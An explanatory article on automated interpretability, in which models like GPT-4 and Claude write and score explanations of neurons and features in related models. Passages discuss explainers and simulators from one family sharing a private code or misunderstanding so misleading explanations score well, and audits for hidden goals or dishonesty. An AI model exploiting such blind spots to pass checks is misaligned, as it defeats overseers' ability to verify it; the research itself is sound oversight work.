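# Automated interpretability: language models explaining the internals of their own model family

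## What it means for one model to explain another's internals

Automated interpretability uses AI models, mostly large language models, to write plain-language explanations of what goes on inside neural networks. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that turn a network's input into its output. These computations need studying because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts it. Anyone with access to a trained model can read what it writes, but the reasons for that output lie in billions of arithmetic steps that no engineer designed one by one.

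In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in the much older GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used models that started out as copies of Anthropic's Claude models to translate the originals' internal states into text. Both times, the explaining model came from the same company as the model it explained. This closeness may make the explanations better, but it may also mean that the two models make the same mistakes.

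### Tokens, layers and a unit for city names

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take the sentence "We flew from Tokyo to Paris", and assume for simplicity that each word is one token. The model gives each token a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta) and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their results to the token's list instead of replacing it. The running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, its value for one token after layer $\ell$ is

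$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k + m_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting list and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of attention and MLP in layer $k$.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, so they change with every sentence, unlike its weights, which are the numbers fixed by training.

A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of an MLP, and it produces one number per token. Suppose a neuron produces 9 on "Tokyo", 8 on "Paris" and 0 on the other four words in a text. The obvious explanation is "city names". Real neurons can come close to this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two neurons from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B: one in the lowest layer that responds primarily to Houston, and another five layers up that responds to various places in Texas.

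Many neurons respond to things with no connection that a person can see, such as city names and legal clauses. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most commonly suspected cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

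Researchers commonly respond by looking for features instead. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. It is another list of numbers, $v$, as long as $h$. One simple measure of its activation on a token is the dot product $\langle h, v \rangle$, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In an example from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), $v$ is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", so "city names" is a fitting explanation of $v$.

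To find such directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that learns from the activations of the first while the first stays frozen. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

The first equation turns the activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature. The second uses that list to compute $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. The $W$s and $b$s are the autoencoder's weights, and $f$ and $g$ are simple fixed functions. Training brings $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$ while keeping almost all entries of $z$ at zero for any one token. Only a few features should be active on "Tokyo", and ideally one of them is active only on city names.

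An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, and the part it misses has no feature and therefore no explanation. This is one reason Arora and colleagues returned to studying neurons. They found that MLP neurons can account for a behaviour about as compactly as autoencoder features do, with no reconstruction error. The choice of unit is still open, and explainers have been applied to both neurons and features.

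A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. In the best-known example, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that promote the word "Austin". A more direct path operated alongside it.

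Such a tracing is a guess until someone changes an activation on purpose and watches the output. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had played no part in the answer, it should have stayed "Austin". Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise on Llama. Automatic tracing gave them 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five groups altered the model's top answer, but changing those of the sixth, labelled "state", did not, although its descriptions fit the explanation as well as the others did.

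### Too many units to read

A researcher can interpret a neuron by hand by collecting passages on which it responds strongly and looking for what they have in common. OpenAI noted in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that this does not scale. The GPT-2 model in that work has 307,200 neurons. At five minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 13 years to interpret them all, and the model was already four years old and tiny by the standards of 2023.

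Moving from neurons to features made the units easier to interpret but much more numerous. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, first released by Anthropic in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) went up to 34 million features on a single middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. At five minutes per feature, interpreting all 34 million by hand would take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call manual interpretation at this scale infeasible.

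One motive for this work is to catch problems that a model's outputs may not reveal, such as deception and biased rules of thumb, which OpenAI gave as examples. Someone looking for these does not know in advance which units to examine, so a sample small enough to read by hand could miss them, even if it showed what a typical unit does.

### Subject, explainer, simulator and judge

The subject model (some papers write "target model") is the one whose internals are being explained. The explainer is the model that writes the explanation. For the city neuron, the explainer might receive a batch of passages with the neuron's activation beside each token, and answer "city names".

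A simulator then uses that explanation, without access to the neuron, to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of some text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. In the Tokyo and Paris sentence, the true activations are 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 8. From "city names", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 10, which gives a correlation above 0.99. From "Japan", it might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which gives about 0.69. "Place names" would score the same as "city names" here because the sentence contains no river or country, and the score can distinguish two explanations only if the text includes tokens for which their predictions differ.

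The judge grades an explanation, a claim or a whole report. For instance, Li and colleagues had a language model score new explanations against reference explanations from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. Its grades agreed with human ones 81.25% of the time. A simulator's predictions can be checked against true activations, but this judge had only the reference text, which was also produced by an automated procedure.

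One model can fill several of these roles. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a case in which GPT-4 was both explainer and simulator and GPT-2 was the subject. In principle, a model could explain itself, simulate its own neurons from the explanation and grade the result. Even when the models are separate, the simulator is itself an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect a good description or just the simulator's skill at guessing patterns. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) raises this problem about simulators in general.

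### How closely two models can be related

Lineage here means how closely the explainer is related to the subject model, from being the same model to having no relation. Most of the examples below come from Li and colleagues, who kept the subject model fixed and varied the explainer.

| Degree of lineage | Explainer | Subject model |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Llama-3.1-8B |
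| Fine-tuned copy | Llama-3.1-8B after extra training on sample explanations | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Same family, another size | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Same developer, another generation | GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
| Different developer | Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba | Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta |

An unchanged model can explain its own features because researchers can insert the vector $v$ where the numbers for an ordinary word would go and ask the model to define that "word". A fine-tuned copy gets the same kind of input after being trained on many examples. Li and colleagues concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, since the extra training changes the explainer but not the model being explained. They also tried intermediate cases, using Llama-3-8B (the previous release at the same size) and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

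A copy has a practical advantage because its residual stream starts out with the same coordinates as the subject's, so the vector for city names can be inserted without conversion. To use Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B as explainers, Li and colleagues also had to train a linear map that converts the subject's vectors into ones the explainer can use. According to Barez and colleagues, developers of explainers that take in activations directly usually start with a copy of the subject because this tends to work better than starting with another model. The stronger idea behind the practice is the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain its own internals more accurately than another model can. Barez and colleagues think such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but should not be relied on.

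None of this carries over directly to GPT-4 and GPT-2. The two models share a developer but not weights, and GPT-4 never received GPT-2's activations as vectors. It read text with activation values written as numbers, which a model from any other company could also have done. If the relationship between the two models made a difference, it must have been through similar training or similar habits of description.

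Explainers from other developers are also common. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists a case where GPT-4o-mini describes neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. It also lists Paulo and colleagues as using both Llama-3.1-70B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, so Llama-3.1-8B had one explainer from its own family and one from another developer.

### From a hypothesis to an audit finding

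Whenever a model explains the internals of a related model, we need to ask whether the explainer is accurate and whether anyone can verify this without trusting the explainer or other models in its family.

An explanation can help a model predict a unit's activations and still mislead a human reader. Suppose a unit responds only to capital cities, the explainer writes "city names", and a simulator from the same family also treats "city" as meaning "capital". The simulator would predict correctly and the explanation would score high, but a person would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cities in general. Bills and colleagues considered a version of this worry, that explanations might predict a neuron well in ways people cannot interpret. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked this by asking people, who preferred the explanations with higher scores.

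An intervention is a different kind of check because the result depends on what the subject model does next, not on how another model interprets a phrase. It still leaves room for wishful interpretation, which Lindsey and colleagues limited by fixing their labels and groupings before they measured the interventions' effects.

How much checking an explanation needs depends on its use. As a hypothesis, "city names" is useful if it helps a researcher decide what to test next. If it is wrong, the result is a failed experiment, and a cheap explainer that is right half the time could still save a lot of work. An audit finding needs more checking because other people, such as a regulator or a company deciding whether to release a model, rely on it without redoing the analysis. Barez and colleagues want regulators to distinguish between these uses and to treat automated explanations as weak evidence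 until they have passed human or causal checks.

Explanations need those checks even when they are fluent and confident. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons and found that even the most confident had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal effect on the concepts that the descriptions named.

Human checking is limited by the same problem of scale that led to automation. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%. For 34 million features, that is 1.7 million explanations, or about 70 years of work at five minutes each. A few hundred would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, which may be all that is needed to choose an explainer. But the most valuable finding in an audit is often that something, such as a hidden goal, is absent, and a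 low average error rate cannot show that. The explanation that matters may be one that nobody reviewed, or the relevant unit may have no explanation at all.

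## GPT-4 explaining the neurons of GPT-2

Researchers had already built programs to describe the neurons of image-recognition networks when Bills and colleagues published their work on GPT-2 on 9 May 2023. They used GPT-4 as the explainer and simulator for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Atkinson and Feucht cite an estimate of about 1.75 trillion weights for GPT-4, which would make it over a thousand times larger than GPT-2 XL. Most later methods for scoring explanations grew out of the one Bills and colleagues used, according to Zhang and Wang (2026) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (SAE is short for sparse autoencoder).

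### Explain, simulate, score

A program runs GPT-2 on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and records how strongly every neuron responds to every token. For each neuron it then picks the five excerpts with the highest activations, as Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. GPT-4 receives these as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation beside it as a whole number from 0 to 10. Guided by a few solved examples, GPT-4 writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to.

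GPT-4 explained the 131st neuron in GPT-2's fifth layer with the phrase "citations". *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces this example with a passage about anointing something with cedar and depositing it in earthenware jars. The passage reads like a quotation from an old text, so "citations" probably means quoted passages here, although the word could just as well mean references.

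GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. Given only the explanatory phrase, it predicts the neuron's activation on each token of new text as a whole number from 0 to 10.

If $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ is the simulated one, the score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are averages over all the tokens.

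*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024) lists a GPT-2 neuron that responds to words for movement with the feet, such as "ran", "danced" and "hopped". Suppose its activations on the words of "The children danced and hopped outside" are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0, and GPT-4 explains the neuron too narrowly, as "dancing". From that explanation, the simulator might predict 0, 1, 9, 0, 2, 0. The averages are 2.33 and 2, the numerator is 56, and the two sums under the square root are 67.33 and 62, so the correlation is about 0.87.

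### Wrong explanations with high scores

The explanation "dancing" is wrong, even though a score of 0.87 would put it among the best in the project. Nobody who read it would expect "hopped" to activate the neuron three quarters as strongly as "danced". Even if the simulator had predicted 0 for "hopped" and been exactly right on every other token, the score would still have been 0.76. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so halving all the simulated activations would leave the score at 0.87.

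The result also depends on the choice of test text. Zhang and Wang describe two versions of the test, one with five random excerpts and one that adds five on which the neuron is especially active. Most neurons respond rarely, so five random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. The second version avoids this problem, but half of its text is the kind GPT-4 saw when it wrote the explanation.

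Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, discovered a neuron for "don't stop" and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad, according to the contributions list that Bills and colleagues published. If GPT-4 explains such a neuron as "stop", the simulator still predicts correctly on the excerpts with high activations, because "stop" follows "don't" or "can't" in them. Random excerpts seldom contain "stop", so the mistake rarely lowers the score. Gao and colleagues later generalised this criticism in their 2024 paper on autoencoders. EleutherAI, a research group that develops a rival method, agrees that simulation favours recall (covering the text that activates the unit) over precision (excluding the text that does not). Later scoring methods measure both recall and precision.

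A high score does not show that a neuron represents only one concept. Zhang and Wang point out that if explanations can be any length, GPT-4 can list several unrelated triggers for a polysemantic neuron and still score well.

### Replacing a neuron with its simulation

A neuron could follow its explanation perfectly and still make no difference to what GPT-2 writes. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second measure, ablation scoring, which feeds the simulated activations back into GPT-2:

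$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal output on the text $x$, meaning the probability it gives to every possible next token at each position. In $m(x, n = s(x))$, neuron $n$ takes the simulated activations instead of its own. In $m(x, n = \mu)$, it takes its average activation everywhere. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over texts, and AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence averaged over positions. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, that divergence is

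$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{M(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q(t)\log\frac{Q(t)}{M(t)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. It is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose that fixing a neuron at its average activation changes GPT-2's output by 0.010, and that replacing its activations with the simulated ones changes the output by 0.004. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that does no better than the average scores 0.

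This is an intervention, and Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard of the two measures. But it takes a lot of compute, since GPT-2 has to process the text again for each neuron with the replaced activations. Bills and colleagues therefore mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) adapted the correlation and ablation scores to ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, and found that correlation predicted the ablation score. The relationship was quadratic, so a modest correlation went with a tiny ablation score. Their best method averaged 0.38 on correlation and 0.07 on ablation. They also report that most of the GPT-2 explanations scored very close to 0 on ablation with random text. Correlation may be good enough to rank explanations, but it makes them look much better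 than ablation does.

Oikarinen and Weng also questioned relying on top excerpts. In ResNet-50, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for about 1.5% of its effect on the network's performance, and the top 10% for about 31%. GPT-4 received five excerpts out of 60,000, or 0.008%. An image network is weak evidence about GPT-2, but if the pattern is at all similar, GPT-4 based its explanations on a very small part of what each neuron does.

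### Most neurons scored poorly

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, puts the number at about 1,700. Both figures are about half a percent of the neurons or less, and OpenAI said the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the rescaled predictions account for, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, or about 2%, and scores fell further in deeper layers. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4 explain a new random sample of 480 neurons, using the original prompt and a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator, the average score was 0.12.

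Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", in OpenAI's words, and GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones. OpenAI staff made some of the best finds. Steven Bills found a neuron that responds when a pattern breaks, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Dan Mossing found neurons for similes by comparing neurons with a baseline built on individual tokens. Pichat and colleagues mention other neurons from the project that depend on context, including one for "had" in hypothetical sentences and one for "together" after "get".

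One experiment produced much higher scores by changing what GPT-4 had to explain. Bills and colleagues began with a random direction in layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction so that its true activations matched them better. Repeating these steps gave directions with an average score of 0.718, higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons.

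This result showed that layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 can describe, which was encouraging for later work on features. It did not show that GPT-2 uses these directions, or that a set of them would cover most of what the layer does. A high score is also less impressive here than for a given neuron, because the researchers fitted the direction to the explanation as well as the explanation to the direction.

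### Larger explainers, larger subjects and people

Bills and colleagues also varied the size of each model. Larger explainers wrote better explanations, but the improvement was slow. Larger simulators predicted better but did not reach human performance. The size of the subject model had the strongest effect. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as it grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain.

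This matters for any plan to have a model explain itself or a close relative of the same size. GPT-4 had about as large an advantage over GPT-2 as was possible in 2023, and it still explained few neurons well. If scores rise slowly with the explainer's size and fall quickly with the subject's, then scaling up both together should lower the scores. This conclusion applies only to this method, in which the explainer reads activations as numbers in a text, and the trend might be different for an explainer that takes in activations directly.

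OpenAI had human contractors write explanations for comparison and concluded that GPT-4's were worse. It raised GPT-4's scores by having it think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Scores also rose when OpenAI trained the model being explained with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output.

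The prompt's format caused some of the difficulty. The original list of tokens and numbers used four times as many tokens as the text itself and was hard for a person to follow. Lee and colleagues tried giving the explainer the plain excerpts, each followed by a list of its most activating tokens. On random neurons, this raised the average score of GPT-3.5's explanations from 0.096 to 0.125, but GPT-4's barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. GPT-4, though a much stronger model, therefore did no better than GPT-3.5 with the new prompt, at least on a test this noisy. Many of these neurons may have no short description.

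### Testing the most confident explanations

Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested whether each responded to everything its explanation covered and to nothing else.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers checked these sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and excluded the rest. Precision is the share of the sentences that activated the neuron. The researchers then searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided whether that text fitted the explanation. Recall is the share of that text that did.

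Even for the top half-percent of neurons, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, so about a third of the words that fitted the explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated it did not fit the explanation. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to "most" and to words of comparison, was active on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

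The explanations did contain real information. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so an explanation scored 0.95 was no more reliable than one scored 0.8. The scores could still be useful overall, because the sample left out every neuron below 0.8, and a correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about the rest.

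The recall figure may slightly understate the quality of GPT-4's explanations, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had said only that high-scoring explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The precision figure is harder to excuse, because a stricter threshold would count fewer of the listed words as activating the neuron and could only lower precision.

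Huang and colleagues explain how such errors can coexist with high scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "2000 and 2001". The error comes to light only if "2001" appears in the test text. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

The mistake in the explanation would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time, assuming "2001" does not also appear in the top five excerpts. If someone tests "2000" and "2001" equally often, precision is 0.5 and the mistake is obvious.

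Their second set of tests checked whether changing a neuron's activation had the expected effect on GPT-2's output. GPT-2 can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, including converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. These concepts covered about 80,000 of the explanations.

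Changing a single neuron did not alter the answer as predicted on any task tested, so the researchers changed groups, beginning with the neurons that GPT-4's scores linked most confidently to the concept. On most tasks this worked about as well as changing the same number of random neurons. Explanations about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Neurons chosen directly for responding to the right tokens, without any explanation, had a much stronger effect.

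If individual neurons were simply the wrong unit of analysis, no way of choosing them should have helped, but in that last comparison one did. GPT-4's explanations were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The comparison was not quite even, since the researchers chose the better-performing neurons using the test inputs themselves. Huang and colleagues also concluded that individual neurons were not the best level of analysis, a question that Arora and colleagues reopened in 2026.

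Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language was precise enough. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not cover pasta. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. A person could ask the explainer what it meant, but this method has no step for that. They suggested using a programming language instead, which would remove the ambiguity but produce explanations that fewer people can read.

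OpenAI acknowledged much of this when it released the work. It warned that some neurons may be impossible to describe briefly because they represent many concepts, or one that people have no word for. The method described the text that activates a neuron but not the neuron's effects. For instance, a neuron that activates on full stops might help GPT-2 predict a capital letter or count sentences. Because the explanations described correlations rather than mechanisms, even high-scoring ones could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

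This is a good answer to the causal tests, because OpenAI never said its explanations met that standard. It is a weaker answer to the precision result, because "Thursday" in a plain English sentence is hardly unfamiliar text. OpenAI wanted eventually to use such methods to find safety problems in its largest models, and said there was "a long way to go" before the methods could reveal dishonesty. An auditor looking for dishonesty needs to know what a neuron does to the output, so the causal failures still matter for that goal.

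### GPT-4 as both author and examiner

Each score depended on how closely GPT-4's predictions matched GPT-2's true activations, so GPT-4 could not simply give itself a high score. Thousands of the scores were low, which shows that it could fail this test.

GPT-4 controlled what the words in an explanation meant, since it both wrote and interpreted them. If the explainer and simulator share a misunderstanding, such as taking "city" to mean "capital", or share what amounts to a code, a misleading explanation can still score well. Oikarinen and Weng therefore argue for using different models in the two roles. GPT-4 was also a worse simulator than a person, so some good explanations probably got lower scores than they deserved.

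Bills and colleagues tested whether high scores came from a code, meaning phrases that meant something only to GPT-4. If they did, people comparing explanations with a neuron's activations should have had no particular preference for the high-scoring ones. Atkinson and Feucht report that people did prefer them, which is good evidence against widespread use of a code. There was also little reason for a code to develop, since nobody had trained GPT-4 to raise these scores. The danger would be greater for an explainer trained on them.

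The same check is much less effective at catching misunderstandings. Weng (2025) notes that studies using crowdsourced ratings are noisy and typically show people only the inputs that activate a neuron most. A rater who sees "don't stop" five times may accept "stop" as the explanation. Results from Lee and colleagues also suggest this weakness. Five of them rated GPT-4's explanations of neurons with original scores above 0.35, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation. They gave those from the original prompt an average of 4.4 out of 5. For neurons chosen by the same rule, such explanations scored an average of only 0.23 when a GPT-3.5 model used them to simulate the neurons. The weaker simulator may account for part of that gap, but an explanation can satisfy a knowledgeable person looking at activations and still be a poor basis for predicting them.

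A more direct test would be to change the simulator and see whether the explainer loses its advantage. Oikarinen and Weng did this with image models. They took explanations either from human-made labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used a larger SigLIP model as the simulator. The SigLIP explanations scored higher (0.38 against 0.29 on ResNet-50), and the researchers suspected that this was partly because the two SigLIP models represented concepts in similar ways. The SigLIP explanations still scored higher with a simulator from a different family, so this similarity cannot have been the whole reason.

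Outsiders could not fully run the equivalent test on GPT-4. The scoring method requires the probabilities that the simulator assigns to its possible answers, and Lee and colleagues found that OpenAI's public interface did not provide them for GPT-4. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator instead, so their re-scoring still relied on a model from the same developer as the explainer and the subject.

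## Language models labelling millions of features

Researchers kept most of the GPT-2 project's method when they switched from explaining neurons to explaining features. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a Claude model described features of a one-layer transformer and then predicted their activations from those descriptions. Templeton and colleagues did much the same for Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. They also had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model of the same generation, grade how well descriptions of Sonnet's features matched the text that activated them.

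Features were much easier to label than neurons. Paulo and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B, using a test on which an explanation written for a different unit scores about 0.5. The median score was 0.81 for explanations of features and 0.55 for explanations of neurons, even though the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token.

Some researchers still worked with neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated several explanations per neuron from different sets of excerpts and scored them by simulation. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top-scoring explanations, so the explainer was a modified copy of the model it explained. The copy received the excerpts as text, so its access to the neurons was no more direct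 than GPT-4's access to GPT-2's neurons.

Transluce reported that the descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics, but the training had selected for high scores on one of those metrics, which weakens the result.

### Detection and fuzzing

The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI is open source, and most of the studies below use all or part of it. It runs the subject model on 10 million tokens of web text and records when each feature is active. For each feature, it gives an explainer model (Llama-3.1-70B) 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed underneath. The explainer then writes a short description of the feature.

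The explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. For one feature, the excerpts that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Excerpts from the whole range of activations led to a broader explanation that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the wider sample led to a vague description of prepositions and articles. On average, the wider sample led to slightly better explanations.

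The pipeline scores an explanation by how well it predicts whether the feature is active on a given text. A typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of contexts, so predicting when it is inactive matters more than predicting exactly how strongly it activates. The usual test set has 100 excerpts on which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it is inactive.

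In detection, a scorer model receives the explanation and five shuffled excerpts at a time. It answers 1 for each excerpt if it predicts that the feature is active anywhere in it, and 0 otherwise. Given the explanation "city names" and the excerpt "We flew from Tokyo to Paris", it should answer 1. In fuzzing, some words are marked, and the scorer must judge whether every marked word fits the explanation. It should accept the same sentence if "Tokyo" and "Paris" are marked, and reject it if "flew" is marked.

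The pipeline also has two cheaper scores. Embedding scoring turns the explanation and the excerpts into lists of numbers and checks whether the explanation is closer to the active excerpts than to the others. Surprisal scoring checks whether the explanation helps a language model predict the active excerpts. The costs below are for 100,000 features, with Llama-3.1-70B as the scorer for fuzzing, detection and simulation. The last two columns are rank correlations.

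| Score | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agreed with human ratings slightly better than simulation scores did, at a fifth of the cost or less. The ratings covered only 81 explanations, so the difference is weak evidence, but these results give little reason to pay more for simulation. Scoring is still the expensive part of the pipeline. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used it on 540 features for about $50, of which $45 went on scoring.

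The same explanation can score very differently under different scoring methods. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about which sentences the feature responds in. The label for a web-address feature scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of the address activated the feature.

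The explainer did not have to come from the same model family as the subject. On features of Google's Gemma-2-9B, explanations by Llama-3.1-70B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.75 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and human-written ones, and 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B's. Human-written explanations scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against about 0.30 for those by Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

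### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores the results of many fuzzing tests. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small, and asked how well a simple rule could do if it ignored both the explanation and the text. The measure is balanced accuracy,

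$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\right)$$

which is 0.5 for guessing. The language models that had scored these runs reached 0.838.

A rule that only counts marks reached 0.969 by answering "no" whenever an excerpt has exactly $n$ of them. In an active excerpt, the program marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum. An inactive excerpt has no such tokens, so the program marks a fixed number $n$ of them, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so inactive excerpts end up with more marks (3.6 on average, against 1.9 in active ones).

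The 0.969 score is a little unfair because a real scorer would not know $n$. Chen also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a run, giving a "yes" to every excerpt with fewer marks than the largest number in that run. In a test specified in advance on 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The evidence from Gemma, with only 27 runs, was inconclusive.

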